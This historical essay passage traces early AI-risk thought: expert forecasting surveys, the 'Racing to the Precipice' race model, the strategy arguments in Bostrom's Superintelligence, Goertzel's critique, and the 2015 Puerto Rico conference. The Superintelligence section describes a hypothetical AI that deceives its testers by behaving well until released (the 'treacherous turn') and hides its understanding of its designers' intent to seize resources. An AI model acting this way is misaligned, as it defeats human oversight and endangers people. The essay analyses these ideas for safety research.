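Müller and Bostrom were collecting more expert forecasts while Armstrong and Sotala were questioning the value of such forecasts. FHI's 2011 questionnaire had reached only 35 people at its own conference, and Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample, partly for Bostrom's book. Between late 2012 and May 2013, they emailed 549 invitations to people in four groups and got 170 replies.

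They were careful about wording. They avoided "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "human-level", which might have provoked some respondents or told others what answer to give. Instead they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. Here are the results that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported for each group:

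| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Participants in the two Oxford AGI conferences of December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
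| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

Across the whole sample, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also estimated how soon after its creation machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Few respondents therefore expected a very sudden intelligence explosion, but most thought superintelligence would follow within a generation.

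Each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes. The 31% in the last column is the average total given to the two bad outcomes, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. It includes 18% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The two good outcomes averaged 52% combined.

The pooled figures also depend heavily on respondents from the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. They gave the earliest dates and a 24% probability of existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most cited authors. People at those conferences were mostly committed to building AGI, and they received the questionnaire only about ten days after the event. The 29 replies from the most cited authors are better evidence of what mainstream researchers thought, though 71 of that group didn't reply.

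Some people did not respond because they objected to the questionnaire itself. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer it and called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom printed his reply with his permission. They also pressed 28 people who had not responded, to check whether such absences had skewed the results. Only three answered, and they did not generally expect later dates, but that is too few people to rule out a bias.

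Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to measure opinion, not to produce reliable predictions, which fits with Armstrong and Sotala's doubts. Müller and Bostrom still used the results to argue that research on superintelligence should begin before it was too late. Their argument did not require accurate dates, because the subject was harder to dismiss as the worry of a few philosophers once a fair number of well-informed people thought superintelligence could arrive within decades and might go badly.

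### What later surveys found

These forecasts are now out of date. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all with recent papers at leading AI venues. They asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom had set. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Similar surveys had produced 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the date moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, which included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

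When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the answer was 2116. The two wordings produced answers almost seventy years apart, which is a good reason not to give much weight to Müller and Bostrom's 2040 or any other single figure.

Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence made in 2026 still disagree. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

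Forecasters now get some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the predictions people had registered for that year with what happened. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue. The median forecaster in that group expected machines to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030. A good record over one year is some reason to listen to them, but predicting a year of progress is much easier than predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

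The estimates of danger have changed less than the predicted dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 16.2% on average, close to the 18% that Müller and Bostrom had found for existential catastrophe. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the 2023 average, and the median was only 5%. Müller and Bostrom published only averages for this question, so their typical respondent may also have given an estimate well below 18%.

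### A race to build AI

The orthogonality and convergence theses describe how a finished machine might behave. The people involved, and whether they are competing, affect how carefully it is built. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page FHI technical report, modelled this with game theory. According to MIRI's announcement, *New Paper*, Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI, so this report was also a joint product of FHI and MIRI.

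In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

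Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The stronger team leads by Δ and chooses safety s. If the weaker team lets it win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the weaker team's expected payoff is

s(1 − e).

To win instead, the weaker team must make up the difference in capability by taking fewer precautions, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. It then values success at the full 1, so its expected payoff is just under

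s − Δ.

Undercutting the leader is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e). This simplifies to es > Δ, or s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with a sentence of explanation in place of the algebra.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. At that level, the weaker team expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from standing aside and no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from undercutting, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the weaker team would expect 0.3 from standing aside and almost 0.4 from undercutting, so it would undercut. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe, while a lead of 0.05 would result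 in a 90% chance of disaster.

Both teams would do better with an enforceable agreement. If the weaker team could bind itself not to undercut the leader, the leader could take every precaution. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the weaker team's from 0.2 to 0.5, even though it would still lose the race. Without such an agreement, they end up with a 60% risk because neither can rely on the other.

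### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even that, which they thought was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. They assumed that chance spreads capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in skill matter more and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

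| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the first row, if both teams are completely safe and one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to that team, so the gain is 0.005. But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and the cut adds a 1% risk of disaster in those cases, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team cuts its safety.

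Once the teams can see each other's capabilities, the same small cut in safety may decide the race. A team that is 0.01 behind in capability, and would otherwise certainly lose, can win by being slightly less careful than the leader. The leader knows this and cuts its own safety first. Small leads are also the most common when capabilities are random, so dangerous contests come up often.

A team that knows only its own capability has a different reason to skip precautions when it is weak. It will probably lose, and skipping them does harm only if it wins. But the outcome is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which requires all the teams to be weak at once. That quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows, whereas two strong teams can easily be close in capability. Private knowledge is therefore worse than public knowledge in the first row of the table and better in the second.

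The paper's abstract is therefore too simple in saying that danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The body of the paper shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are low. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in some situations and keep it secret in others, and they add that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need. A policymaker would have to know both enmity and µ to choose between sharing and secrecy, and nobody has a way to measure either.

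### What the model assumes

Most of the danger in the model comes from the assumption that more safety always slows a team down. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* questioned this, because a system may have to be safe in some respects to work well in the real world. If so, part of s would add to a team's score, and competition would encourage that part. They also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that could impose a minimum level of safety on both teams would stop them from competing by going below it.

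The race also has only one winner, whose AI decides everything. If a second-placed team could still profit, as second-placed firms usually do, it would have less reason to take risks. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. This probably makes the model too optimistic, because a team that underestimated the danger would skip more precautions. The information at issue is only about capability, so the model gives no reason to keep safety methods secret. A method that let teams take precautions with less delay would ease the trade-off between safety and speed that drives the race.

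The exact percentages depend on these assumptions and on the even spread of capabilities, so they are not forecasts. The basic mechanism depends less on them, because a close rival is a reason to be less careful as long as winning matters a great deal and precautions take time.

Armstrong and colleagues also used the model to look for ways to reduce the risk. Lower enmity helps in all three cases, so they suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, and agreeing on common aims. They also favoured mergers, because fewer teams usually means less risk. However, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk by making a weak winner less likely. Funders could favour technical approaches in which a reckless team gains little. The paper is about strategy rather than technical safety, since these decisions belong to governments,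 funders and heads of laboratories. Bostrom returned to race dynamics in *Superintelligence*, and later in a paper on how open AI developers should be.

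## The strategy argued for in Superintelligence, 2014

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, five years after he began the project it grew out of. Most of the book is about what a superintelligence could do and how its makers might control it. The last two chapters, "The strategic picture" and "Crunch time", are about what people should do before one is built. Bostrom warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he does not know which ones.

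### The case for danger

The argument starts with an intelligence explosion. If a machine improves itself quickly enough, the project that built it may gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The machine could then form a *singleton*, a single global authority with no serious rival, and the future would depend on its goals. Bostrom's two earlier theses are that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. People are a possible threat, and their bodies and surroundings contain useful material, so a machine could wipe them out while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them.

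Giving the machine a kinder goal is harder than it sounds. If its goal is to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into a grin. If the designers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A superintelligence would probably understand that its designers meant something else, but it would still pursue the goal they wrote down, and it could use that understanding to keep them from becoming suspicious.

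Testing may not reveal the problem either. Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter driverless cars crash less often and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders, so engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a team builds a general AI and tests it in a closed environment, where it behaves perfectly. A hostile AI would behave as well as a friendly one if it were clever enough to know that good behaviour would get it released. By this point, anyone who objects has to argue against good test results, a large industry and a long history of false alarms. Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when a hostile system becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

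Bostrom calls catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" but admits that his reasoning leaves some points unresolved. His argument is weaker if AI improves gradually and several systems keep pace with one another, because people could then learn from failures before any system could take over. Readers can take the strategy chapters seriously without thinking disaster is likely. Bostrom argues that an intelligence explosion would deserve the closest study even if its probability were only moderately small.

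### From whether to when

Bostrom begins his case for the strategy with a reply that scientists often make when a policymaker wants to cut funding for a field because it might lead to a dangerous technology. They say the cut would be futile, because someone somewhere will develop anything that is feasible. Bostrom points out that they almost never make this argument about an increase in their funding, although it would apply equally well.

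He suggests that self-interest may explain the double standard, but he also offers a more respectable explanation. A technology may bring a benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the world as a whole. If other countries will develop it anyway, the harm will happen whatever this country does, so it may as well have the benefit. Every country can reason this way, and the world ends up with the harm.

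The scientists' argument relies on an assumption close to what Bostrom calls the *technological completion conjecture*. The conjecture is that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* traces the idea to his 2009 essay "The Future of Humanity". In the book he compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up first wherever someone pours it, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

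Bostrom accepts the conjecture for the sake of argument but denies that it makes policy futile. Research might in fact stop, for example because of a catastrophe. More importantly, the effects of a technology depend on when it arrives, who has it and what else exists by then. An engineered virus does less damage if a broad antiviral drug already exists. A government that could not prevent the virus from eventually becoming possible might still be able to pay for the drug to be developed first.

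This leads back to *differential technological development*, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom had named in 2002. In the book he gives most weight to technologies that raise or reduce existential risk. The benefit comes from the lead that protective technologies gain, so an imaginary device that accelerated everything by the same factor would make no difference. Bostrom cites the economist Harvey Averch, according to whom American science policy between 1945 and 1984 was mostly a debate about how much to spend and whether to pick winners, in which the participants took for granted that progress was good.

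### Earlier or later

Superintelligence is a difficult case for this principle because it would create one large risk but might remove most others. A well-designed superintelligence could deflect asteroids, stop pandemics and prevent wars. It could also protect people from molecular nanotechnology, which could not protect them from a badly designed superintelligence.

To see why the order matters, suppose that superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% chance. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it deals with nanotechnology, so the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is

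10% + (90% × 30%) = 37%.

There can therefore be a case for developing the more dangerous technology first. Bostrom mentions in an endnote that the opposite order might be useful practice, because dealing with nanotechnology could push countries into building better institutions before they faced something harder.

That argument concerns only the order in which the two technologies arrive, since superintelligence could come before nanotechnology in either 2040 or 2140. Bostrom thinks superintelligence would probably be safer if it came later. In the decade before the book, researchers had come up with most of the best ideas for controlling a superintelligence, so a few more decades might bring a great deal of progress. War and cruelty might also continue to decline, and governments might get better at cooperating.

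Bostrom estimates the danger of delaying superintelligence by distinguishing two kinds of risk. *State risks*, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up for as long as a situation lasts. *Step risks* come from making a transition, like crossing a minefield, which is no safer for someone who runs twice as fast. The creation of superintelligence might be mostly a step risk. If state risks came to 0.1% a year, the rate the Stern Review assumed, a ten-year delay would add about 1%. That would be worth accepting if the extra preparation reduced a 30% step risk to 29%. Bostrom considered existing state risks low enough to justify a delay of this length.

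Bostrom also returned to cognitive enhancement, which FHI had stopped working on around 2010. Cleverer scientists would build AI sooner and leave less time to prepare, but he still tentatively favoured enhancement. He argued that intelligence would help safety work more, because controlling a superintelligence depends more on insight than on experience, while building one involves a lot of trial and error. He would argue against enhancement if the danger were a new weapon that gave every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, because countries would need time to learn to live in peace and cleverer people might invent the weapon sooner.

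### Brain emulation as a worked example

It may be impossible to speed up a good technology without also speeding up a bad one. Bostrom calls this a *technology coupling*, a term he owes to Carl Shulman. His main example is whole brain emulation, for which FHI had published its roadmap in 2008. Some people hoped that software copies of human minds would be safer than AI designed from scratch. If they were right, differential technological development would seem to favour funding brain emulation. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this.

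Research on brain emulation might instead produce *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows parts of the brain's design but has no human motives. Scans and models of the brain would give AI researchers new ideas long before anyone could copy a whole person, and researchers could use these ideas to build neuromorphic AI, perhaps without understanding why it worked. This has already happened on a small scale, since artificial neurons came out of work on brain anatomy and reinforcement learning out of behaviourist psychology. Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI would probably be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Someone who funded emulation research to get the best outcome could therefore get the worst one, and in that case would have done better not to fund it.

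Emulations may also be less safe than they sound. Researchers know the strengths and weaknesses of human minds, but not what would happen to a mind if they copied it, sped it up and altered it. An emulation might inherit human motives, but humans can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows how even a decent person would behave if offered control of the world.

The last reason is that emulation would not make AI go away. AI would remain the more powerful technology, so someone would probably develop it afterwards, and humanity would have two dangerous transitions to survive. If the first has a probability p₁ of catastrophe and the second p₂, the total is

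p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

If going straight to AI carries a 30% risk and emulation a 15% risk, developing emulation first is safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 18%. It might, because emulations that ran 100,000 times faster than a brain, with a six-month lead over their rivals, would have the equivalent of 50,000 years to work on safe AI. But this assumes that the first emulations are careful and cooperative and that nobody interferes with them.

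Bostrom concludes that promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about humans controlling AI, is not much worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and thinks emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time. He advises anyone who still wants to support emulation to fund brain scanning rather than computer models of the brain, because the models would do more to advance AI.

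### Faster computers

Better hardware brings AI closer and leaves less time to learn how to control it. It also lets programmers use computing power in place of understanding, by generating and testing huge numbers of designs until one works, without knowing why it does. And if hardware improves faster than software, whoever writes the right program will have far more computing power than the program needs. Bostrom calls this surplus a *hardware overhang*. The AI could use it to become superintelligent before anyone had time to react. Cheap computing power would also help small projects compete with large ones, and he thinks the large ones may be more likely to solve the control problem.

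Faster progress in hardware could also have benefits. A fast takeoff is more likely to leave one power in charge, which could prevent wars and races afterwards, and an early superintelligence might prevent other disasters. Bostrom still concludes, tentatively, that faster hardware progress is undesirable. He doesn't propose slowing the chip industry, because he doubts that anyone concerned about the risk could have much effect on it. But he thinks it is useful to know whether faster progress would be good or bad, in case somebody later finds a way to influence it.

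Bostrom was less sure about economic growth. In an interview with The Register (2015), he said that countries tend to develop better rule of law as they get richer, but that growth could also increase investment in AI and leave "less time to get our act together".

### What people alive today might gain

These conclusions depend on what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, in which everyone counts equally whenever they live, and bringing happy people into existence has great value. In the person-affecting perspective, the only people who count are those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The case for speed is then strong, because almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that went well could probably keep them alive and healthy indefinitely.

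In an endnote, Bostrom supposes that 1% of people die each year and that an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance of killing everyone. For existing people as a group, having the explosion a year earlier might be worth raising that risk to 21%. From the impersonal perspective, this would be a terrible trade, because the extra percentage point also puts all future generations at risk.

Deaths are concentrated among the old and frail, so most people's chance of dying in any given year is well below 1%. In the example, if an intelligence explosion were a year away, most people would therefore benefit from delaying it another year to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Most people would have the same reason to delay it again the next year, so it might never happen, even if everyone who ever lived agreed that it should happen at some point. Bostrom expected that failures of coordination,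 among other things, would prevent such an endless pause.

Bostrom returned to the subject in a working paper twelve years later. *Superintelligence* already contains the argument that existing people may gain from faster AI development, though Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the paper as a case for "cautious acceleration" and a striking change from the book's precaution. Much of the difference between the book and the paper comes from whose interests he counts.

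### Collaboration and the common good

Bostrom uses the race model described above to show why rival projects might neglect safety. The book makes an even broader claim than the original report, treating more information as always worse on average, although the report's formulas contain exceptions. A project can also hurry because of an imagined rival. The Allies rushed to build an atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. If the competitors were states, one that was falling behind might attack the leader's project, and the leader might strike first to prevent this.

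Collaboration would reduce these dangers and help researchers share ideas about safety. Bostrom also expects it to spread the benefits more widely. He considers this only fair, because a project that builds a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it.

Bostrom thinks selfish people should usually want to share too. If the observable universe is otherwise uninhabited, it contains more than one galaxy for every living person. Most people would choose one galaxy for certain over a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so they should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on winning everything. But an equal share would not satisfy someone who wants to be the richest person alive, or a utilitarian who would fill the galaxies with happy people and so values a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one.

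The best time to make such a deal is early, before anyone knows who will win, because a project that is clearly about to finish first has less to gain from sharing. But in 2014 governments did not take superintelligence seriously enough to agree to a formal global project, and a joint project might have brought superintelligence closer. Bostrom therefore proposed starting with a moral norm, the *common good principle*, that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and follow "widely shared ethical ideals".

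A company could follow the principle by adopting a *windfall clause*, a promise to distribute any annual profit above, say, a trillion dollars among everyone on Earth. Hardly any company expects to earn that much, so the promise costs almost nothing. States could make a similar promise about any income above 90% of the world's total. But such a promise becomes extremely expensive when the windfall is near. Bostrom says the guarantee is valuable only insofar as people can trust it, and suggests that the principle might later become part of laws and treaties.

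### Strategy and capacity first

In "Crunch time", Bostrom asks which problems are worth working on. He argues that a discovery is useful because it gives people the answer earlier than they would otherwise have had it. A mathematician who solves a famous problem a few years before someone else would have may show great talent but achieve very little. Philosophers could similarly leave some of their oldest questions to cleverer successors and concentrate on making sure that humanity survives to have them.

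Bostrom looks for problems that people need to solve before an intelligence explosion and where a little extra effort would make a large difference. Extra effort would make little difference to world peace, because many people already work on it and the obstacles are great. He also wants work that would help in a wide range of scenarios, by means that people with different moral views could accept. Some technical problems in AI don't meet this standard, because solving them would bring powerful AI closer without doing as much for safety.

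The two activities Bostrom thinks best meet his criteria are strategic analysis and capacity-building. By strategic analysis he means the search for *crucial considerations*, ideas that would change the direction of what people should do and not only the details. Without them, a hard-working campaigner may be like a brave soldier fighting on the wrong side. For example, someone could easily spend years promoting brain emulation as a safer path before realising that the most likely result was neuromorphic AI.

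Capacity-building means assembling donors and researchers who take the long-term future seriously and can change course when they learn something new. Bostrom especially wanted good early funders, because they could influence the field's culture. He thought it could be worth giving up some short-term technical progress to recruit people who cared about safety. He also hoped for AI projects that would abandon years of expensive work if they discovered another design was slightly safer, although he admitted such institutions would not be easy to build.

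Bostrom prioritizes gaining knowledge and building a flexible group of supporters because both would probably help whether speeding up many of the technologies he discusses turned out to be good or bad. Nobody knew which it would be, so money spent on those technologies could do harm. An early start on knowledge and support would also make later work more effective, but his own race model implies that knowing more can be dangerous.

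The conclusion also suited FHI, which already did strategic analysis and field-building. Bostrom had suggested that researchers are biased toward arguments for funding research, and readers could fairly apply this to him. His argument could still be right, but it needs more support than his confidence that these two activities are beneficial.

The book lists technical safety research after these, as one of several more specific opportunities. Bostrom also wanted AI researchers to adopt good safety practices, endorse the common good principle and promise to take more precautions as superintelligence came closer. He added that "pious words are not sufficient", but hoped that people who made such promises might gradually come to mean them.

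### What Bostrom wrote about regulation

Bostrom doesn't call for a moratorium, a licensing system or a regulator for AI in either chapter. He says that it could be preferable to slow the development of superintelligence, and that governments can influence a technology's arrival through funding and "other policy instruments". But he doesn't recommend that they use these instruments on AI immediately. He also has doubts about government control, because a single state that oversaw a successful project might keep the benefits for itself, or for a small political elite.

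Bostrom thought a complete halt was out of reach. Near the end of the book, he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with their own trigger, and there is no adult. The chance that all of them will put it down seems "almost negligible". An endnote cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who had reported a consensus among cadets and staff at the West Point military academy that the American government would not restrain AI research, even if it might lead to catastrophe, for fear that a rival would get ahead. This is limited evidence of how governments behave, since it records only one group's impression.

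The Register reported in May 2015 that Bostrom considered it premature to involve governments in international symposiums or global treaties. He wanted targeted research on the control problem and on decision theory, meaning here how an AI would make its choices. Considering treaties premature still allows for them later, as does the book's suggestion that the common good principle might become law.

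### Goertzel's reading

Ben Goertzel, who was developing an open-source AI system called OpenCog and had helped Bostrom organise FHI's 2012 conference, understood the book very differently. In a review essay that shares the book's main title, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), he summarised Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI "should be heavily regulated" and perhaps restricted to a few government-approved researchers.

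Goertzel's main evidence is a passage about a joint project between states, which he took as a proposal for the world's governments to control AI research and protect a small elite. In it, Bostrom writes that the project's scientists might have to live in isolation, with a single monitored channel to the outside world. He adds that the United Nations could in principle sponsor a project that employed only one scientist.

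This misreads the passage. Bostrom is describing the security a joint project would need, and he uses the lone scientist to show that many people can have a say in a project's aims without working on it. A few lines later, he says the best form of collaboration for now may be one without formal agreements. His May 2015 interview is also hard to reconcile with a plan for immediate international control.

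Still, Goertzel's interpretation is understandable. He concedes that Bostrom never quite says what he attributes to him, but complains that Bostrom's careful qualifications leave a stronger impression than any single sentence does. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly complains that the book often does not state the conclusions readers should draw. A moral norm and more research are a mild response to a danger as large as Bostrom suggests. If superintelligence is that dangerous, and safer when it comes later, a government that could slow it down would seem to have good reason to do so.

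Goertzel's other criticisms do not depend on this reading. He accuses Bostrom of repeatedly claiming that a disaster is possible and then suggesting that it is likely. As mentioned, he also objects that the orthogonality thesis concerns possible minds rather than the ones people are likely to build. Goertzel thought AI was less likely to kill everyone than Bostrom did, and more likely to save people from terrorists with other advanced weapons. With his estimates in the calculation above, slowing AI could easily increase the total risk. Neither man had a reliable way to measure these probabilities.

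Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about experiments. Bostrom expected extreme intellectual ability to matter more than trial and error in solving the control problem. Goertzel suggested looking for treacherous turns in simulations and in AI systems well below human level. If this works, part of the safety research has to wait until there are suitable systems to test, so delaying AI development before then is worth less. Bostrom warned that a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence that a stronger one would be safe, but testers would still learn something important if the weak system deceived them.

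Goertzel also objected to the idea that only a small, exceptionally gifted group could make AI safe. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called a government-backed restriction of AI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny", because people with guns and money would control those few. Goertzel preferred open-source development, which would let many more people contribute and might produce several AIs that balanced one another. He admitted that anyone with bad intentions could copy the code.

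Goertzel and Bostrom agreed that halting AI was unrealistic. Goertzel thought that stopping all advanced technology would take something like a global police state and probably wouldn't work even then. Stopping only AI would mean giving up its help against other dangers. He was also sceptical about regulation, since governments struggle to control even nuclear weapons, which require special materials and expensive machinery and have few commercial uses. The comparison is weaker now that companies train the most capable AI systems on huge numbers of specialised chips.

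### Testing the premises

Critics of the completion conjecture can point to technologies that people have held back. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries have banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Defenders can answer that only a few decades have passed, and that the conjecture applies only if research continues. But this makes the conjecture very hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that a missing technology will arrive later. Cloning a person would also give an army or a company no great advantage over its rivals, so restraint is easier than it would be with AI.

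The conjecture doesn't show that a halt is impossible, since it applies only if research continues. Bostrom's judgement that AI research will not stop rests on the comparison with children and a bomb. Suppose there were twenty AI projects, each with a 95% chance of holding back. If they decided independently, the chance that all twenty would hold back is only about 36%. Under a treaty with inspections, each project could hold back on condition that the others did, so their decisions would no longer be independent and the odds would change. Beyond the report from West Point, Bostrom offers little evidence about whether governments could agree on such a treaty.

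It may also be impossible to predict which technology will arrive first. Bostrom partly accepts this. He says that investing in brain emulation would change the order only if AI were slightly ahead of emulation. Otherwise the money would just bring emulation forward, or help AI. He also thinks the dates are too uncertain for this kind of argument to matter much. However, differential technological development does not always require such a forecast. Research on controlling AI is useful if it is ready before superintelligence, whether superintelligence comes before or after nanotechnology.

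A harder problem is that safety research may speed up AI. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so companies can sell more of it and spend the proceeds on a more powerful one. Collaboration has the same drawback, because researchers who exchange ideas about safety also exchange ideas about capability. Bostrom acknowledges both points and warns that safety work of this kind "could easily be a net negative". He recommends that researchers choose carefully what to work on and what to publish. This advice is hard to follow because it is often unclear in advance who will find a result useful. But very few people worked on safety in 2014, so they could make a large difference to it while adding little to the much larger effort to make AI more capable.

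## The 2015 grants and the founding of the Strategic AI Research Centre

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had recommended finding early donors and researchers who took the long-term future seriously. Within about a year of the book's publication, one of its admirers had paid for most of a research competition on AI safety. FHI won the largest award, $1.5 million for a joint AI policy centre with Cambridge.

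### Praise from technologists

Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and some of its best-known admirers worked in technology. The Future of Humanity Institute, on its page for the book, quotes Elon Musk, who called it worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI." In March 2015, Musk and Bill Gates discussed AI at the Boao Forum in China. Musk compared it to nuclear research, where releasing the energy is easy and containing it is hard, and wanted far more effort to go into AI safety than into advancing AI. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence*, Gates took the risk just as seriously and said he would "highly recommend" the book.

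Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He also called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

None of them wanted to give up on AI. Gates recommended the book again in June 2016, along with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning. In the World Economic Forum's *These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI* (2016), he describes AI as "the holy grail" and the most exciting thing going on. Altman and Musk helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015. A reader could accept Bostrom's account of the danger and conclude that the right people should build the technology first, but acting on that conclusion adds a competitor to the race Bostrom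 had warned about.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit founded in 2014, turned this interest into a research programme. Its founders included Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, its president, who had written the 2005 *Nature* paper on extinction risk with Bostrom. From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which Tallinn helped pay for.

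The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, the route to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, so that people from competing laboratories could speak frankly. Bostrom and Musk both spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Armstrong, Dewey, Ord and Sandberg also attended from FHI.

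Demis Hassabis had been a guest speaker at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. For the Puerto Rico conference, he was on the organising committee with Stuart Russell, Russell's co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and Hassabis's two DeepMind co-founders. Leading AI researchers were therefore helping to run the event, whereas at FHI's conferences a few AI researchers had joined people who already worried about superintelligence.

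The conference led to an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and an attached document gave examples. By 11 January more than 70 people had signed, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in machine learning, and five people from FHI.

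The letter refers to the "potential pitfalls" of AI, and the attached examples include unemployment and inequality. It does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or regulation. Ben Goertzel, who had attacked Bostrom's book, could sign it without changing his mind. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many AI researchers agreed with Bostrom, but they show that a large part of the profession was willing to call safety a legitimate subject of research, which few had done when Müller was worrying about "theological speculation".

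### Musk's $10 million

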